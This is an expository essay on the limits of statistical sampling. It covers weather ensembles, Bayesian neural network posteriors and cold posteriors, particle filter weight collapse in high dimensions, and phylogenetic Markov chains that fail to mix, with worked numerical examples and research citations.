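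More likely, the extra members hid some of the model error. Suppose a model runs too cold everywhere by half a standard deviation, and temperatures follow a normal curve. With 50 members, about 5.5% of outcomes would be hotter than every member. With 7,424 members, that would fall to 0.08%, because the hottest member would be much more extreme. But adding members wouldn't correct the model's probabilities. It would still give just under a 4% chance to a heatwave whose true chance was 10%.

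So the fall from 5.8% to 0.6% overstates how much the forecasts improved. The remaining misses are still about 45 times as common as a perfect ensemble of that size would produce. Simulation error can explain almost none of them, so the rest must come from the model, its starting states or errors in the record of what happened.

These comparisons are rough. A heatwave covers many neighbouring places at once, so one summer provides far fewer independent tests than the map has points, just as the 51 state results in an election were not 51 independent tests. Each member's summer maximum also comes from 92 separate forecasts, which probably makes it a little higher than the maximum of one continuous summer.

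Mahesh and colleagues avoid the second problem by checking individual forecasts ten days ahead. Among warmer-than-average outcomes, 3.5% were hotter than every member of the 50-member physics ensemble. If about half of all outcomes count as warmer than average, a perfect ensemble of that size would miss up to 3.9% of them, so the physics ensemble's size alone could explain its misses. The huge ensemble, with 7,424 members, covered most of these misses but missed another 0.32% that the physics ensemble had covered. A perfect ensemble of that size would have missed only about 0.03% in total. Here the extra members fixed a real shortage of draws, and the remaining misses again came mostly from the emulator's own error.

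Could the tail have been estimated without so many members? Statisticians have formulas, known as extreme value theory, that extrapolate from the largest values in a sample to still larger ones. For the 99.9th percentile of average land temperature, Mahesh and colleagues needed about 7,000 members when they read the value directly from the ensemble, and about 3,000 with such a formula. (They judged both against the full ensemble, in which only seven members lie above that percentile, so the standard of comparison is itself uncertain.)

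Risser and colleagues extrapolated to the same percentile from 58 members. Their estimates were on average nearly 0.25°C cooler than the full ensemble's, with uncertainty intervals about 2.7°C wide. The intervals should have contained the full ensemble's value at 95% of places, but did so at 91.7%. The formula had replaced some simulation error with approximation error. For a user who can tolerate an uncertainty of a degree or two, it may still be a better choice than running 7,366 more forecasts.

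### Spending the compute on something else

Emulators reduce the compute needed for each draw, but sampling error is still inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws. An emulator that produces 100 times as many draws with the same compute therefore adds only one decimal digit of precision.

The emulator needs little compute per forecast, but it depends on a physics model that needs much more. It learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF produces by combining observations with its physics model, and its forecasts start from the same reconstruction. Mahesh and colleagues therefore say that their system does not replace physics-based forecasting. Risser and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper in which, according to its title, Zhang and colleagues report that physics-based models outperform AI at forecasting record-breaking extremes. People most want a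 huge ensemble for these events, but the training data contain the fewest examples of them.

Physics-based ensembles have stayed small. In 2026, Risser and colleagues put their practical size at 50 to 100 members. ECMWF had far more computing power in 2023 than in 1996, but its ensemble still had 50 members after an upgrade on 28 June 2023 that refined the grid from 18 to 9 kilometres.

The (1 + 1/M) law helps to explain that choice. Halving the grid spacing quadruples the number of grid points on the map and usually requires shorter time steps, so it can take about eight times as much computing. Using that computing for more members instead would have raised the ensemble from 50 to 400 and improved the CRPS by 1.7%. A finer grid is better for the average user if it improves the score by more than that, and unlike extra members, it can reduce model error. Somebody worried about a one-in-a-thousand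 flood might reasonably have preferred the 400 members.

Newer emulators also tend to compete on the quality of each member. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) describes a learned ensemble with just 51 members. A forecast started five days before England first exceeded 40°C in July 2022 put temperatures over England and northern France at an average of 7.7 degrees above normal. The actual figure was 9.35 degrees, well inside the members' range of 4.1 to 12.1.

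Forecasts of Typhoon Hinnamnor, which turned towards Korea and Japan in September 2022, show how much a change of model can matter. Five days ahead, the average position in *Sonny-ENS* was 112 kilometres from the storm's actual position. The error was 178 kilometres for FGN, another learned model, and 351 for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. This is a single storm, so luck may have played a part, but having too few members can't explain most of the 239-kilometre gap between the physics ensemble and *Sonny-ENS*. Even if the physics ensemble's members were scattered around their average with a standard deviation of 400 kilometres, the average of 50 members would have a standard error of about 57 kilometres.

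## Bayesian neural networks: when exact sampling does not mean better predictions

The huge weather ensemble used 29 separately trained versions of its network because the same training data are compatible with many different networks. Bayesian statisticians deal with this more systematically by averaging the predictions of every possible network, weighting each by its posterior probability. In 2021 a group with 512 of Google's specialised processors did this about as exactly as anyone could. The averaged predictions were better than those of an ordinary network on clean test images, but not on blurred or noisy ones.

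### A posterior over weights

An image classifier is a formula that turns the pixel values of a picture into a probability for each possible label. The formula contains thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each intended to raise the probability of the correct labels for a small batch of training images. The result is a single setting of the weights.

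The Bayesian version treats the weights like θ in the coin problem. The prior is usually a separate normal curve for each weight, centred on zero. The likelihood is the product, over all the training images, of the probabilities that the network gives to the correct labels. To label a new image, the program averages the predictions of S networks drawn from the posterior:

probability of a label ≈ (1/S) × sum of the S networks' probabilities for that label

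Drawing those networks is hard. CIFAR-10, a common benchmark, has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. A network that gives every correct label a probability of 90% has a likelihood of 0.9⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is about 10²⁴² times the likelihood of a network that gives them 89%. Almost all the posterior probability therefore lies in a tiny fraction of the possible weight settings, and nobody knows a formula for drawing from that fraction directly. Weights drawn at random from the prior would give the correct labels about 10% each and would never land there. In practice, the program has to find a good setting and move away from it gradually, so each draw is only slightly different from the last.

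### What dependence between draws costs

The accept-or-reject rule from the coin example is called the Metropolis step, and it works by balancing the moves between settings. Suppose setting A is twice as probable as setting B, and the program is equally likely to propose a move in either direction. The program always accepts a move from B to A, but accepts a move from A to B only half the time. If the chain spends twice as long at A as at B, it makes equally many moves each way, so those proportions persist. The same is true of every other pair of settings.

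With hundreds of thousands of weights, though, a random change of any size almost always makes the network worse. The program must either take tiny steps or reject nearly every proposal, and in both cases neighbouring draws are almost identical. Statisticians measure this with the autocorrelation time, τ. If ρₖ is the correlation between draws k steps apart, then

τ = 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)

effective sample size = N / τ

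Independent draws have a τ of 1. The Stan run from the University of British Columbia had 1,000 draws and an effective sample size of 331, so its τ was about 3.

Suppose instead that τ is 50, which happens when neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.96 that fades steadily with distance. Then 10,000 draws are worth 200 independent ones. For an event with a probability of one half, the standard error is √(0.25/200) = 0.035, about seven times the 0.005 that independent draws would give. Getting back to 0.005 takes 500,000 draws. The square-root law still holds, but every level of precision now takes 50 times as much computing. (In some problems τ itself grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.)

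Keeping only every 50th draw doesn't solve this problem. The 200 remaining draws would have an effective sample size of only about 150, because neighbouring draws would still have a correlation of about 0.14. Thinning this way would save disk space but discard a quarter of the information in the original draws.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) reduces τ by making long, directed moves. It treats the current settings as the position of a ball on a landscape whose valleys are the settings with high posterior probability. The program gives the ball a random push and computes its path in many small steps, using the slope of the ground to update its velocity. The ball's final position is the proposal for the next draw.

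On a perfectly computed path, the ball's total energy would never change and the program would accept every proposal. Because the steps have a finite size, the energy drifts slightly, and the accept-or-reject step corrects for the drift. The program always accepts a proposal if the energy has fallen. It accepts 90% of the time if the energy has risen by 0.1, and 37% of the time if it has risen by 1.

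The slope depends on all the training images, so each small step requires a full pass through the data. Most researchers avoid this by estimating the slope from a small batch of images and leaving out the accept-or-reject step. These stochastic-gradient samplers are much faster, but they add some approximation error.

The usual check that a chain has run long enough is R-hat, which requires several chains with different starting points. It divides the variance of all their pooled draws by the average variance within each chain, and usually takes the square root. If two chains each have a variance of 1 but are centred on 0 and 4, the pooled variance is 5 and R-hat is about 2.2. If the chains sample the same region, R-hat is close to 1. A common rule is to accept any value below 1.1.

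R-hat can't detect a region that every chain has missed. Suppose a tenth of the posterior lies in a separate region that a chain can reach only by starting there, and each of three chains has a 10% chance of doing so. All three will miss it 73% of the time. When they do, R-hat will be close to 1, but an estimated probability could be off by up to 10 percentage points.

### Fifty million passes through the data

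In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on a version of ResNet-20, an image network with roughly 270,000 weights. They used 512 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, to run three chains of 240 draws each. Each draw required about 70,000 steps and took about an hour, so one chain took ten days. The 720 draws required about 50 million passes through the training images, compared with a few hundred for ordinary training.

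They compared the result with a single network trained by SGD and with a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starts. The corrupted images were test pictures with added noise, blur and similar damage.

| Method | Correct on clean images | Correct on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| One network trained by SGD | 83.4% | 71.0% |
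| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |

On clean images, averaging over the posterior with HMC did about six points better than a single network. A deep ensemble achieved most of that gain with a tiny fraction of the compute. On corrupted images, HMC did six points worse than the deep ensemble.

Izmailov and colleagues proposed an explanation later the same year. Suppose one pixel is black in every training image. The data then contain no information about the weight attached to it, so the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior, and each draw gives it a random value. This does no harm as long as the pixel stays black. Ordinary training, by contrast, usually includes a penalty on large weights, which pushes an unused weight towards zero.

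Suppose a two-class network gives a cat a score of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%, and noise then lights up the pixel. If the lit pixel has a value of 3 and its weight has a standard deviation of 1, the sampled networks' scores scatter around 2 with a standard deviation of 3, and their average probability falls to 72%. The network with a weight of zero for that pixel still gives 88%. More draws would only make the estimate of 72% more precise.

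Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, show that such unconstrained directions are common. Networks with more redundant neurons have more combinations of weights that the data barely constrain, and the posterior for those combinations stays close to the prior. Most of these combinations don't affect predictions on familiar inputs, but they may affect predictions on unfamiliar ones.

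The R-hat values leave some doubt about whether HMC sampled the true posterior. R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and for 98% on a second task, judging whether film reviews were positive. For the weights themselves, most values were small but some were very large, so the chains had settled in different regions. One could conclude that HMC had failed and that the averages gave too much influence to regions of poor networks.

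The large R-hats alone don't establish that. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves every prediction unchanged, so a layer of 16 neurons has about 21 trillion equivalent arrangements. Chains that settled in different arrangements could have huge R-hats for their weights and still make the same predictions. But agreement between predictions is also weak evidence of convergence, because all three chains could miss the same part of the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledged that convergence can never be guaranteed. Their experiment probably came closer than any other to the exact posterior of a network that size, but nobody can measure how close it came.

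### Colder than Bayes

A year before the HMC experiment, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, reported that a deliberately wrong posterior made better predictions than the correct one. They raised the posterior to a power:

cold posterior ∝ posterior^(1/T)

T is the temperature, and T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. T = 1/10 gives the posterior that Bayes' rule would produce if every observation had occurred ten times and the prior were raised to the tenth power. For the coin, this means treating 60 heads in 100 tosses as 600 heads in 1,000, which cuts the posterior standard deviation from 0.048 to 0.015.

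Wenzel and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with SGD, and it classified 92.2% of the test images correctly. They then used a stochastic-gradient sampler to draw 27 networks from the posterior and averaged their predictions. At temperature T = 1, which gives the correct posterior, the average did worse than the SGD network. Below T = 1/10, its accuracy and Brier score improved markedly. At T = 1/10,000, where the 50,000 training images count as 500 million, it still beat the correct posterior and the SGD network. For a network classifying film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

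Other researchers had been cooling their posteriors (setting T below 1) for years, in one case because of a programming mistake. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian network that performed well at T = 1. They asked what use more accurate approximations would be if the posterior itself was poor.

Wenzel and colleagues analysed what would happen as the number of draws grew and concluded that simulation error could not explain the gap. Having only 27 draws was a plausible cause because networks drawn at T = 1 differ more from one another than cold ones do. If it had been the cause, more computing would have closed the gap.

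### Why cooling might help

*How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* (2020), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, responded within days by questioning whether the posterior itself was at fault, since the sampler might have computed it inaccurately. Wenzel and colleagues had tested this on small networks, using artificial data generated from the model itself. With such data, the correct posterior must give the best predictions on average, so any advantage from cooling would point to a faulty sampler. Their sampler agreed closely with HMC, and both did best at T = 1. On the real images, they varied the batch size from 32 to 256, and cold posteriors predicted better at every size. I don't think these tests fully rule out sampler error, because the artificial test used networks with only ten neurons per layer.

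Cooling can also make up for a crude approximation. According to *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026), a popular simplified posterior can produce predictions that are too spread out, and cooling it can then bring them closer to those of the exact posterior. In such cases, the cooled version predicts better because it follows Bayes' rule more closely.

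Data augmentation is the explanation with the strongest evidence. It means training the network on altered copies of each picture to get more from the data. Wenzel and colleagues randomly flipped images and shifted them by up to four pixels in each direction, which gives 2 × 9 × 9 = 162 versions of every picture. The likelihood still counted each picture as one observation. If the 162 versions together carry more information than one, the likelihood undercounts the data, and a temperature below 1 partly corrects for this. Some earlier researchers used this argument to justify counting each image five or ten times.

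Izmailov and colleagues found that the advantage of cold posteriors disappeared when they turned off data augmentation. Augmentation is also very effective. Ordinary training with it reached 92.2%, while 50 million passes of HMC without it reached 89.6%, although the two networks differed in some details.

Data augmentation can't be the only cause of the cold posterior effect. Wenzel and colleagues' film-review network performed better with a cold posterior even though augmentation did not complicate its likelihood. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) cites work in which the effect persisted even with a likelihood designed to handle augmentation properly.

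Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, proposed that labels carry extra information because people who build image collections often discard pictures on which the labellers disagree. If each labeller has an 80% chance of labelling a picture "dog", the chance that three independent labellers all do so is 0.8³, or 51%. A picture kept because all three agreed should therefore count as three observations, which is the same as a temperature of about 1/3.

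In *Disentangling the roles of curation, data augmentation and the prior in the cold posterior effect* (2021), Noci, Roth and colleagues tested whether curation causes the effect. They produced it by curating data artificially but did not find it in a real curated dataset, so there is little evidence that curation caused the effect Wenzel and colleagues saw.

The remaining possible explanation is the prior. Wenzel and colleagues drew networks from their standard normal prior and gave them real images. A typical network put nearly all the images into the same few classes, which is an implausible belief to hold before seeing any data. The effect also grew with the size of the network. But changing the width of the prior did not remove it, and Izmailov and colleagues found that their results hardly depended on the prior's width or shape. In *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes*, priors based partly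 on the data seem to weaken the effect in small models but strengthen it in larger ones.

Researchers still disagree about how much each cause matters. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, attribute much of the effect to augmentation and the choice of likelihood for classification. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) treats the effect as an open challenge to both priors and samplers, and cites an argument that it persists without augmentation in some architectures. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports the effect in programs that learn to play simple video games by trial and error. In tests at five temperatures, with results averaged over 50 runs each, the programs played better with colder posteriors. Because these programs learn from rewards, the filtering of human labels can't explain the result.

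### Cheaper sampling, and what it gave up

Sampling has become much faster since 2021. Sommer and Rügamer report that once a chain has a good starting point, drawing the samples takes about as long as the initial training, rather than 10 or 100 times as long as before. Their paper argues for wider use of sampling and collects favourable examples, including networks far larger than a ResNet-20. The table shows their scores converted into the typical (geometric mean) probability that each method gave to the correct label.

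| Network | Weights | Alternative | Alternative's probability | Sampling's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | Deep ensemble | 74% | 77% |
| Vision transformer | 22 million | Deep ensemble | 37% | 46% |
| Wide convolutional network | 73 million | Averaged SGD weights | 57% | 73% |

Sampling improves the predicted probabilities more than the accuracy. In the two comparisons with deep ensembles, accuracy rose from 90% to 91% in one and stayed at 77% in the other. Sampling 218 million of the 8 billion weights in a language model made it much better at recognising unfamiliar text but slightly worse at predicting English.

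Much of the speed comes from giving up exactness. Sommer and Rügamer argue against requiring the accept-or-reject step in large networks, because the program would reject so many proposals that simulation error would outweigh the bias the step removes. They concede that nobody can guarantee convergence, and aim for a better approximation instead. They also distrust R-hat here. Computed on the weights, it is uninformative when many settings give the same predictions. Computed on the predictions, it can give better scores to chains that are too alike.

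Extra chains still soon stop improving predictions. Kobialka and colleagues drew as many as 10 million samples from 10,000 chains to map the posteriors of small networks, but the prediction score levelled off after around 10 to 20 chains. They find this reassuring, because new chains would have kept improving the score if the posterior were scattered over many important regions. Another possible explanation is that chains started in the same way keep finding the same kind of region.

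Every prediction also uses every draw. With 1,000 sampled networks, each new image has to be run through all of them. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that some recent Bayesian neural networks take up to 1,000 times as much computing per prediction as an ordinary network, even with the work spread over ten processors. They want researchers to find ways to compress large sets of draws into small ones.

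### The best fit that a wrong model allows

Cold posteriors and corrupted images are both examples of a problem that statisticians had already studied in simpler models. An exact posterior is guaranteed to give the best predictions on average only if the prior and the likelihood describe the world correctly.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved where the posterior goes in that case. Under certain conditions, as data accumulate, it concentrates on the settings that minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth:

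divergence = average of log( true probability of an observation ÷ model's probability of it )

The average is over the observations the world really produces. A divergence of zero means the model is exactly right. If no setting reaches zero, the posterior concentrates on the setting with the lowest divergence among those the prior allows.

*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (2012) describes the shape of the posterior when the model is wrong. In smooth models with a fixed number of unknowns, the posterior approaches a narrow bell curve near the best fit, just as it would if the model were right. But its width no longer measures how far the estimate is likely to be from that best fit. Suppose someone accidentally records every coin toss twice, so that 100 tosses look like 200. The posterior standard deviation will be 0.034 instead of 0.048, and an interval that should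 contain the coin's true share of heads 95% of the time will do so only about 83% of the time. More tosses narrow the interval but do not restore the 95% rate. Raising the posterior's temperature to T = 2 corrects the error in this example, whereas augmented images seem to need cooling.

The centre of an exact posterior can also be misleading. A commute might take about 20 minutes when a bridge is open and about 40 when it is closed. Each happens on half of all days, and times vary around both figures with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. The commuter's model assumes a single average journey time with the same standard deviation. After a year of data, the exact posterior for that average is concentrated near 30 minutes, so the model gives a 68% chance of a journey between 27 and 33 minutes, but only about 1% of journeys fall in that range.

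The commuter could instead use a cruder method, making a separate forecast from each day's journey alone and averaging the forecasts. Half of them would centre near 20 minutes and half near 40, and the predicted chance of a journey of 27 to 33 minutes would fall to 8%. This method approximates the posterior badly, but it predicts better because the averaged forecast accounts for both kinds of day. Deep ensembles may owe some of their success to a similar accident, although nobody has shown that this explains their lead on corrupted images.

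Cooling would not help the commuter, because the posterior is already concentrated in the wrong place. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for changes to the temperature of the likelihood alone. Once there are enough data for the posterior to concentrate, the temperature makes almost no difference to predictions, whether or not the model is right. For the coin, counting every toss ten times moves the predicted chance of heads only from 0.598 to 0.600.

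The proof does not cover Bayesian neural networks because they never meet its assumptions. A ResNet-20 has about five times as many weights as CIFAR-10 has training images, so the data leave much of its posterior spread out, and temperature can still matter a lot.

Approximating the posterior with a simpler curve does not correct a wrong model either. Wang and Blei proved in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* that, in a broad class of models, a common approximation of this kind ends up centred on the same best fit as the exact posterior. With enough data, the commuter would get a forecast of 30 minutes from either method, so the extra compute for exact sampling would not change it.

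Some statisticians therefore want to replace the usual posterior. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) proposes one that stays spread over several settings when their mixture predicts better than any one of them. For the commuter, it could keep some probability near 20 minutes and some near 40. If the commuter also checked whether the bridge was open, the forecasts would usually be right to within 3 minutes.

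## Many variables and many possible trees: when the draws needed grow exponentially

Before a weather centre can run an ensemble, it has to estimate the present state of the atmosphere from its last forecast and the latest observations. The most direct sampling method is easy to program and converges to the exact posterior, but the number of draws needed for even a rough answer grows exponentially with the number of variables. A global weather model would need more draws than any computer could produce. When biologists reconstruct evolutionary trees by sampling, the number of draws needed can also grow exponentially, in their case with the amount of data.

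### Draws that count for more than others

Importance sampling lets a program draw from one distribution, the proposal, and estimate probabilities under another, the target. Each draw gets a weight equal to the target's density at that point divided by the proposal's. To estimate the probability of an event, the program adds up the weights of the draws in which the event happens and divides by the total number of draws.

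A good proposal distribution can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. A standard normal variable exceeds 4 about once in 32,000 draws, so estimating that probability to within 10% takes about 3.2 million ordinary draws. If we draw instead from a normal curve centred on 4 and weight the results, about 450 draws are enough.

A particle filter applies the same idea to a system that changes over time. It runs an ensemble of simulated states, called particles, forward to the time of the next observations, and weights each particle by the likelihood of those observations. Suppose one particle has a temperature of 20°C and another 22°C, and a thermometer with a standard error of 1°C reads 20°C. The weights are in the ratio 1 to 0.135, so the first particle gets 88% of the weight and the second 12%. The filter then usually resamples by drawing a new ensemble from the old one in proportion to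 the weights, so high-weight particles get copied and low-weight ones disappear.

With one thermometer this works well. Now suppose that the state has d independent variables, each with a standard normal prior, and that an instrument measures each one with a standard error of 1. Every reading happens to be zero. A particle with values x₁ to x_d gets the weight

w = exp( −(x₁² + … + x_d²) / 2 )

The effective sample size of N weighted draws is the square of the total weight divided by the total of the squared weights. It equals N if all the weights are the same and 1 if a single draw has all the weight. For one variable, the average of w over the prior is 1/√2 and the average of w² is 1/√3, so with many draws

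effective share of the draws = (1/√2)² ÷ (1/√3) = √3/2 = 0.866

With one variable, the loss is small, at 13% of the draws. Because the variables are independent, the averages multiply, so with d variables the effective share is 0.866 to the power d.

| Variables | Effective share | Draws needed for 100 effective ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.866 | 115 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 420 |
| 40 | 0.003 | 32,000 |
| 100 | 6 in 10 million | 180 million |
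| 200 | 3 in 10 trillion | 310 trillion |

With 100 variables, the difference between two particles' log weights has a standard deviation of 10, and a difference of 10 makes one weight 22,000 times the other. In an ensemble of ordinary size, the best particle therefore gets nearly all the weight. The filter estimates a probability close to 0 or 100% for every event, depending on whether the event happened in that particle's simulation. Resampling can't help, since it only copies that particle.

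The row of zeros is an easy case, because real readings would scatter around the prior mean with a standard deviation of √2. If every reading were that far from the mean, the effective share per variable would be 0.62, and 100 variables would take about 5 × 10²² draws. More accurate instruments increase the number needed, because fewer draws land near the readings. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) analyses this effect and the effects of a vaguer prior and more dimensions, all of which move the posterior further from the prior.

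Snyder, in *Particle filters, the “optimal” proposal and high-dimensional systems*, ran a similar test 1,000 times with 1,000 particles each. Weights close to one became more common as the number of variables rose from 10 to 40 to 160. At 160 variables, the largest weight fell in the histogram bin nearest one in more than 400 of the runs.

Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, proved that the largest weight tends to one as the dimension grows, unless the number of particles grows at least exponentially in the cube root of the dimension. The simulations suggest that it must grow even faster. In *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* (2008), Snyder, Bengtsson and colleagues estimated that a filter with 200 independent variables needs at least 10¹¹ particles to meet a low standard, which is that its average be a better guess than the prior mean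 or the raw observations.

They also found that τ², the variance of the observations' log likelihood from one particle to another, measures difficulty better than dimension does. The required ensemble size grows exponentially with τ². A model with millions of variables could have a small τ² if the variables moved together or if the observations provided little information about them. Global weather models meet neither condition, since they combine vast numbers of fairly independent regions with millions of observations.

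### How far the draws have to reach

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, found that in a fairly general setting, about e^D draws are both necessary and sufficient. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with the target in place of the truth and the proposal in place of the model. With many fewer draws, the sample probably doesn't yet include those that represent most of the target, so the weights will usually average much less than their expected value of 1.

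For the filter with all readings at zero, D is 0.097 per variable. With 100 variables it is 9.7, and e^D is about 16,000. The effective-share formula gives 1.8 million draws for one effective draw. Chatterjee and Diaconis attribute such gaps to the formula's reliance on the variance of the weights, which often overstates the draws needed because very rare, very large weights can dominate it. Their threshold is also imprecise, since the logarithm of the density ratio in this example has a standard deviation of 3.5 under the posterior, a factor of 34 in either direction. By either measure, each added variable multiplies the number of draws needed.

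For a rare event, the target is the part of the distribution where the event happens. In the example of a normal variable above 4, e^D is 32,000 for ordinary draws and about 4 for draws centred on 4. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) tightens the rare-event version of the result to a single necessary and sufficient condition.

Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against judging convergence by the variance of the weights drawn so far, because the sample contains no sign that the important draws are missing until one of them appears.

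### Ways round the collapse, and their errors

One remedy is to use the new observations to move the particles before weighting them. The best-known version, the "optimal" proposal, draws each particle's next state from the states that both the model and the new observations make plausible. In a test problem from Snyder's *Performance Bounds for Particle Filters in High Dimensions*, this cut τ² to a fifth. The same ensemble could then handle about five times as many variables, but the number of particles needed still grew exponentially. The gain depends on randomness in the model's dynamics. Without it, the optimal proposal does no better than the standard one, which ignores the new observations.

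Another remedy is to approach the posterior in stages. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) describes this as an alternative to adding draws, in which a tempering scheme reduces the distance between proposal and target. In the 100-variable example, the program could apply the observations in ten steps, each using a tenth of their log likelihood. The effective share would then be between 66% and 88% at every step, compared with 6 in 10 million if it applied them all at once. But the program must spread the copied particles out again after each step, usually with a Markov chain. For a weather model, that could mean rerunning the forecast for every proposed move.

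Localisation gives up exactness instead. The filter divides the map into blocks and weights the particles separately in each, using only nearby observations. This relies on correlations fading with distance, as they do in many large systems. With independent variables in blocks of ten, about 420 particles give 100 effective draws in every block, whether the state has 100 variables or the ten million or so of a weather model. *Can local particle filters beat the curse of dimensionality?* (Rebeschini and van Handel, 2013) analyses this approach.

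Localisation causes approximation error where correlations have not faded across a block boundary. Suppose two neighbouring temperatures have standard normal priors with a correlation of 0.8, and an instrument with a standard error of 1 measures the first at 2. The exact posterior gives the second an 83% chance of being above zero. If a block boundary separates them, the filter does not use the reading to update the second temperature, so it gives 50%, however many particles it has. With a correlation of only 0.1, the exact answer would be 54%, and the error would be small. Bigger blocks keep more variables far from a boundary, but a block of 50 independent variables already needs about 130,000 particles.

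Weather forecasters often use the ensemble Kalman filter, which moves every member towards the observations and so has no weights to collapse. It calculates the moves from means and covariances alone, which is exact only when all the distributions are normal. Humidity can't be negative, so its distribution is not normal. Snyder shows a map of estimated humidity for 6 August 2008 on which the filter produced negative values, an error that a larger ensemble would not have removed.

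Surace, Kutschireiter and Pfister (2017) argue more generally that filters without importance weights can avoid exponential growth in the number of particles needed, provided that they use the observations to move the particles correctly. The correct movement is hard to compute in most large problems, so it usually has to be approximated.

### Five species and two trees

Biologists compare genetic sequences to infer how species or viruses are related. Each position in the sequences is an observation, and the main unknown is the shape of the tree that joins the sequences. There are 15 possible trees for five species, about two million for ten and more than 10²⁰ for twenty. Programs such as MrBayes and BEAST therefore use Markov chains, which typically propose a new tree by cutting off a branch and reattaching it elsewhere.

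The standard measure of a chain's speed is its mixing time, the number of steps it needs, from the worst starting point, until the distribution of its position is close to the posterior. By convention, "close" means that the two distributions' probabilities for any event differ by at most 25 percentage points.

Mossel and Vigoda (2005), in *Phylogenetic MCMC Algorithms Are Misleading on Mixtures of Trees*, proved that this time can be enormous. They considered data in which half the positions, on average, come from one tree and half from another. That can happen in practice because genes in the same organism may have different histories. With N positions, the full theorem in *Limitations of Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms for Bayesian Inference of phylogeny* (2006) is

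mixing time ≥ c × ε × exp(cN)

Here c is a positive constant and ε is the lowest prior density of any tree. The bound holds for almost every dataset of this kind once N is large.

The likelihood multiplies over positions, so small differences between trees compound. Suppose either of the two true trees makes the data at each position 1% more probable, on average, than any tree between them does. With 1,000 positions, the trees in between are about 20,000 times less probable, and the chain accepts a step down to them about once in 20,000 tries. With 10,000 positions, they are about 10⁴³ times less probable. More data deepens the valley between the two peaks, so the chain stays longer on whichever peak it found first. Its likelihood plot still rises quickly and levels off, as it would if the chain had converged.

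The theorem needs only five species, which have just 15 possible trees, so the problem can be solved by checking each tree. The difficulty lies in how the chain moves between them. Even the exact posterior would be wrong with high confidence, like the commuter's forecast of 30 minutes. The model assumes one tree, and chance differences in the data usually favour one of the two enough to give it nearly all the probability.

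In *Comment on "Phylogenetic MCMC Algorithms Are Misleading on Mixtures of Trees"* (2006), Ronquist and colleagues argued that the conditions were artificial, that standard diagnostics would detect the problem in real data, and that correcting the model would solve it.

### Peaks in real data

Later measurements support the last of those three claims better than the other two. Whidden and Matsen (2015), in *Quantifying MCMC Exploration of Phylogenetic Tree Space*, ran ten chains of a billion steps on each of 17 real datasets and found that separate peaks were common. One dataset with just 27 species had a second peak with about 20% of the posterior probability. The best trees on the two peaks were only two moves apart, but the tree between them was so improbable that no chain visited it.

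Two of ten runs with MrBayes's default settings stopped without finding the second peak. They gave four groupings of species 95–99% support, when the right figure was 75–80%. Another test in *Quantifying MCMC Exploration of Phylogenetic Tree Space* used eight separate chains. In one of its ten repetitions, all eight missed the peak and agreed with one another after 740,000 steps. Their effective sample size for the tree's total length was 3,054 and their R-hat was 1.000. R-hat can't detect a peak that every chain misses, and here that happened with real data and more chains than most people run.

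Harrington, Wishingrad and Thomson (2020), in *Properties of Markov Chain Monte Carlo Performance across Many Empirical Alignments*, surveyed more than 18,000 real analyses. About 99% reached the usual effective sample size of 200 for every quantity other than the tree, but only 37% passed a test of whether separate chains found the same groupings equally often. Longer runs would probably have raised the 37%, so most of the chains weren't necessarily hopelessly stuck. Still, a biologist who checks only the effective sample size, as many do, will miss the most common kind of failure.

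*Biological causes and impacts of rugged tree landscapes in phylodynamic inference* (Gao, Brusselmans and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 large virus datasets from influential papers, running ten chains of 400 million or a billion steps on each. In seven datasets, the chains were still stuck in different regions at the end. In five others, the chains were converging slowly, and the remaining three had no problems.

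Gao and colleagues' 551 Lassa virus sequences produced two peaks separated by a single rearrangement, which was enough to keep the chains from converging. In five billion steps, the chains attempted that rearrangement 36 times in one direction and 43 times in the other, and accepted it twice. When Gao and colleagues removed two sequences, the valley between the peaks disappeared and the chains converged.

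Those two sequences disagreed at 71 positions, 69 of them in the last third of the stretch of genome studied. Gao and colleagues suspect that each sequence combined genetic material from more than one virus, because of a double infection or contamination. If so, Mossel and Vigoda's mixtures were less artificial than their critics thought. But the critics were still right that the solution was to fix the mismatch between data and model, since removing the two sequences helped more than running billions of extra steps.

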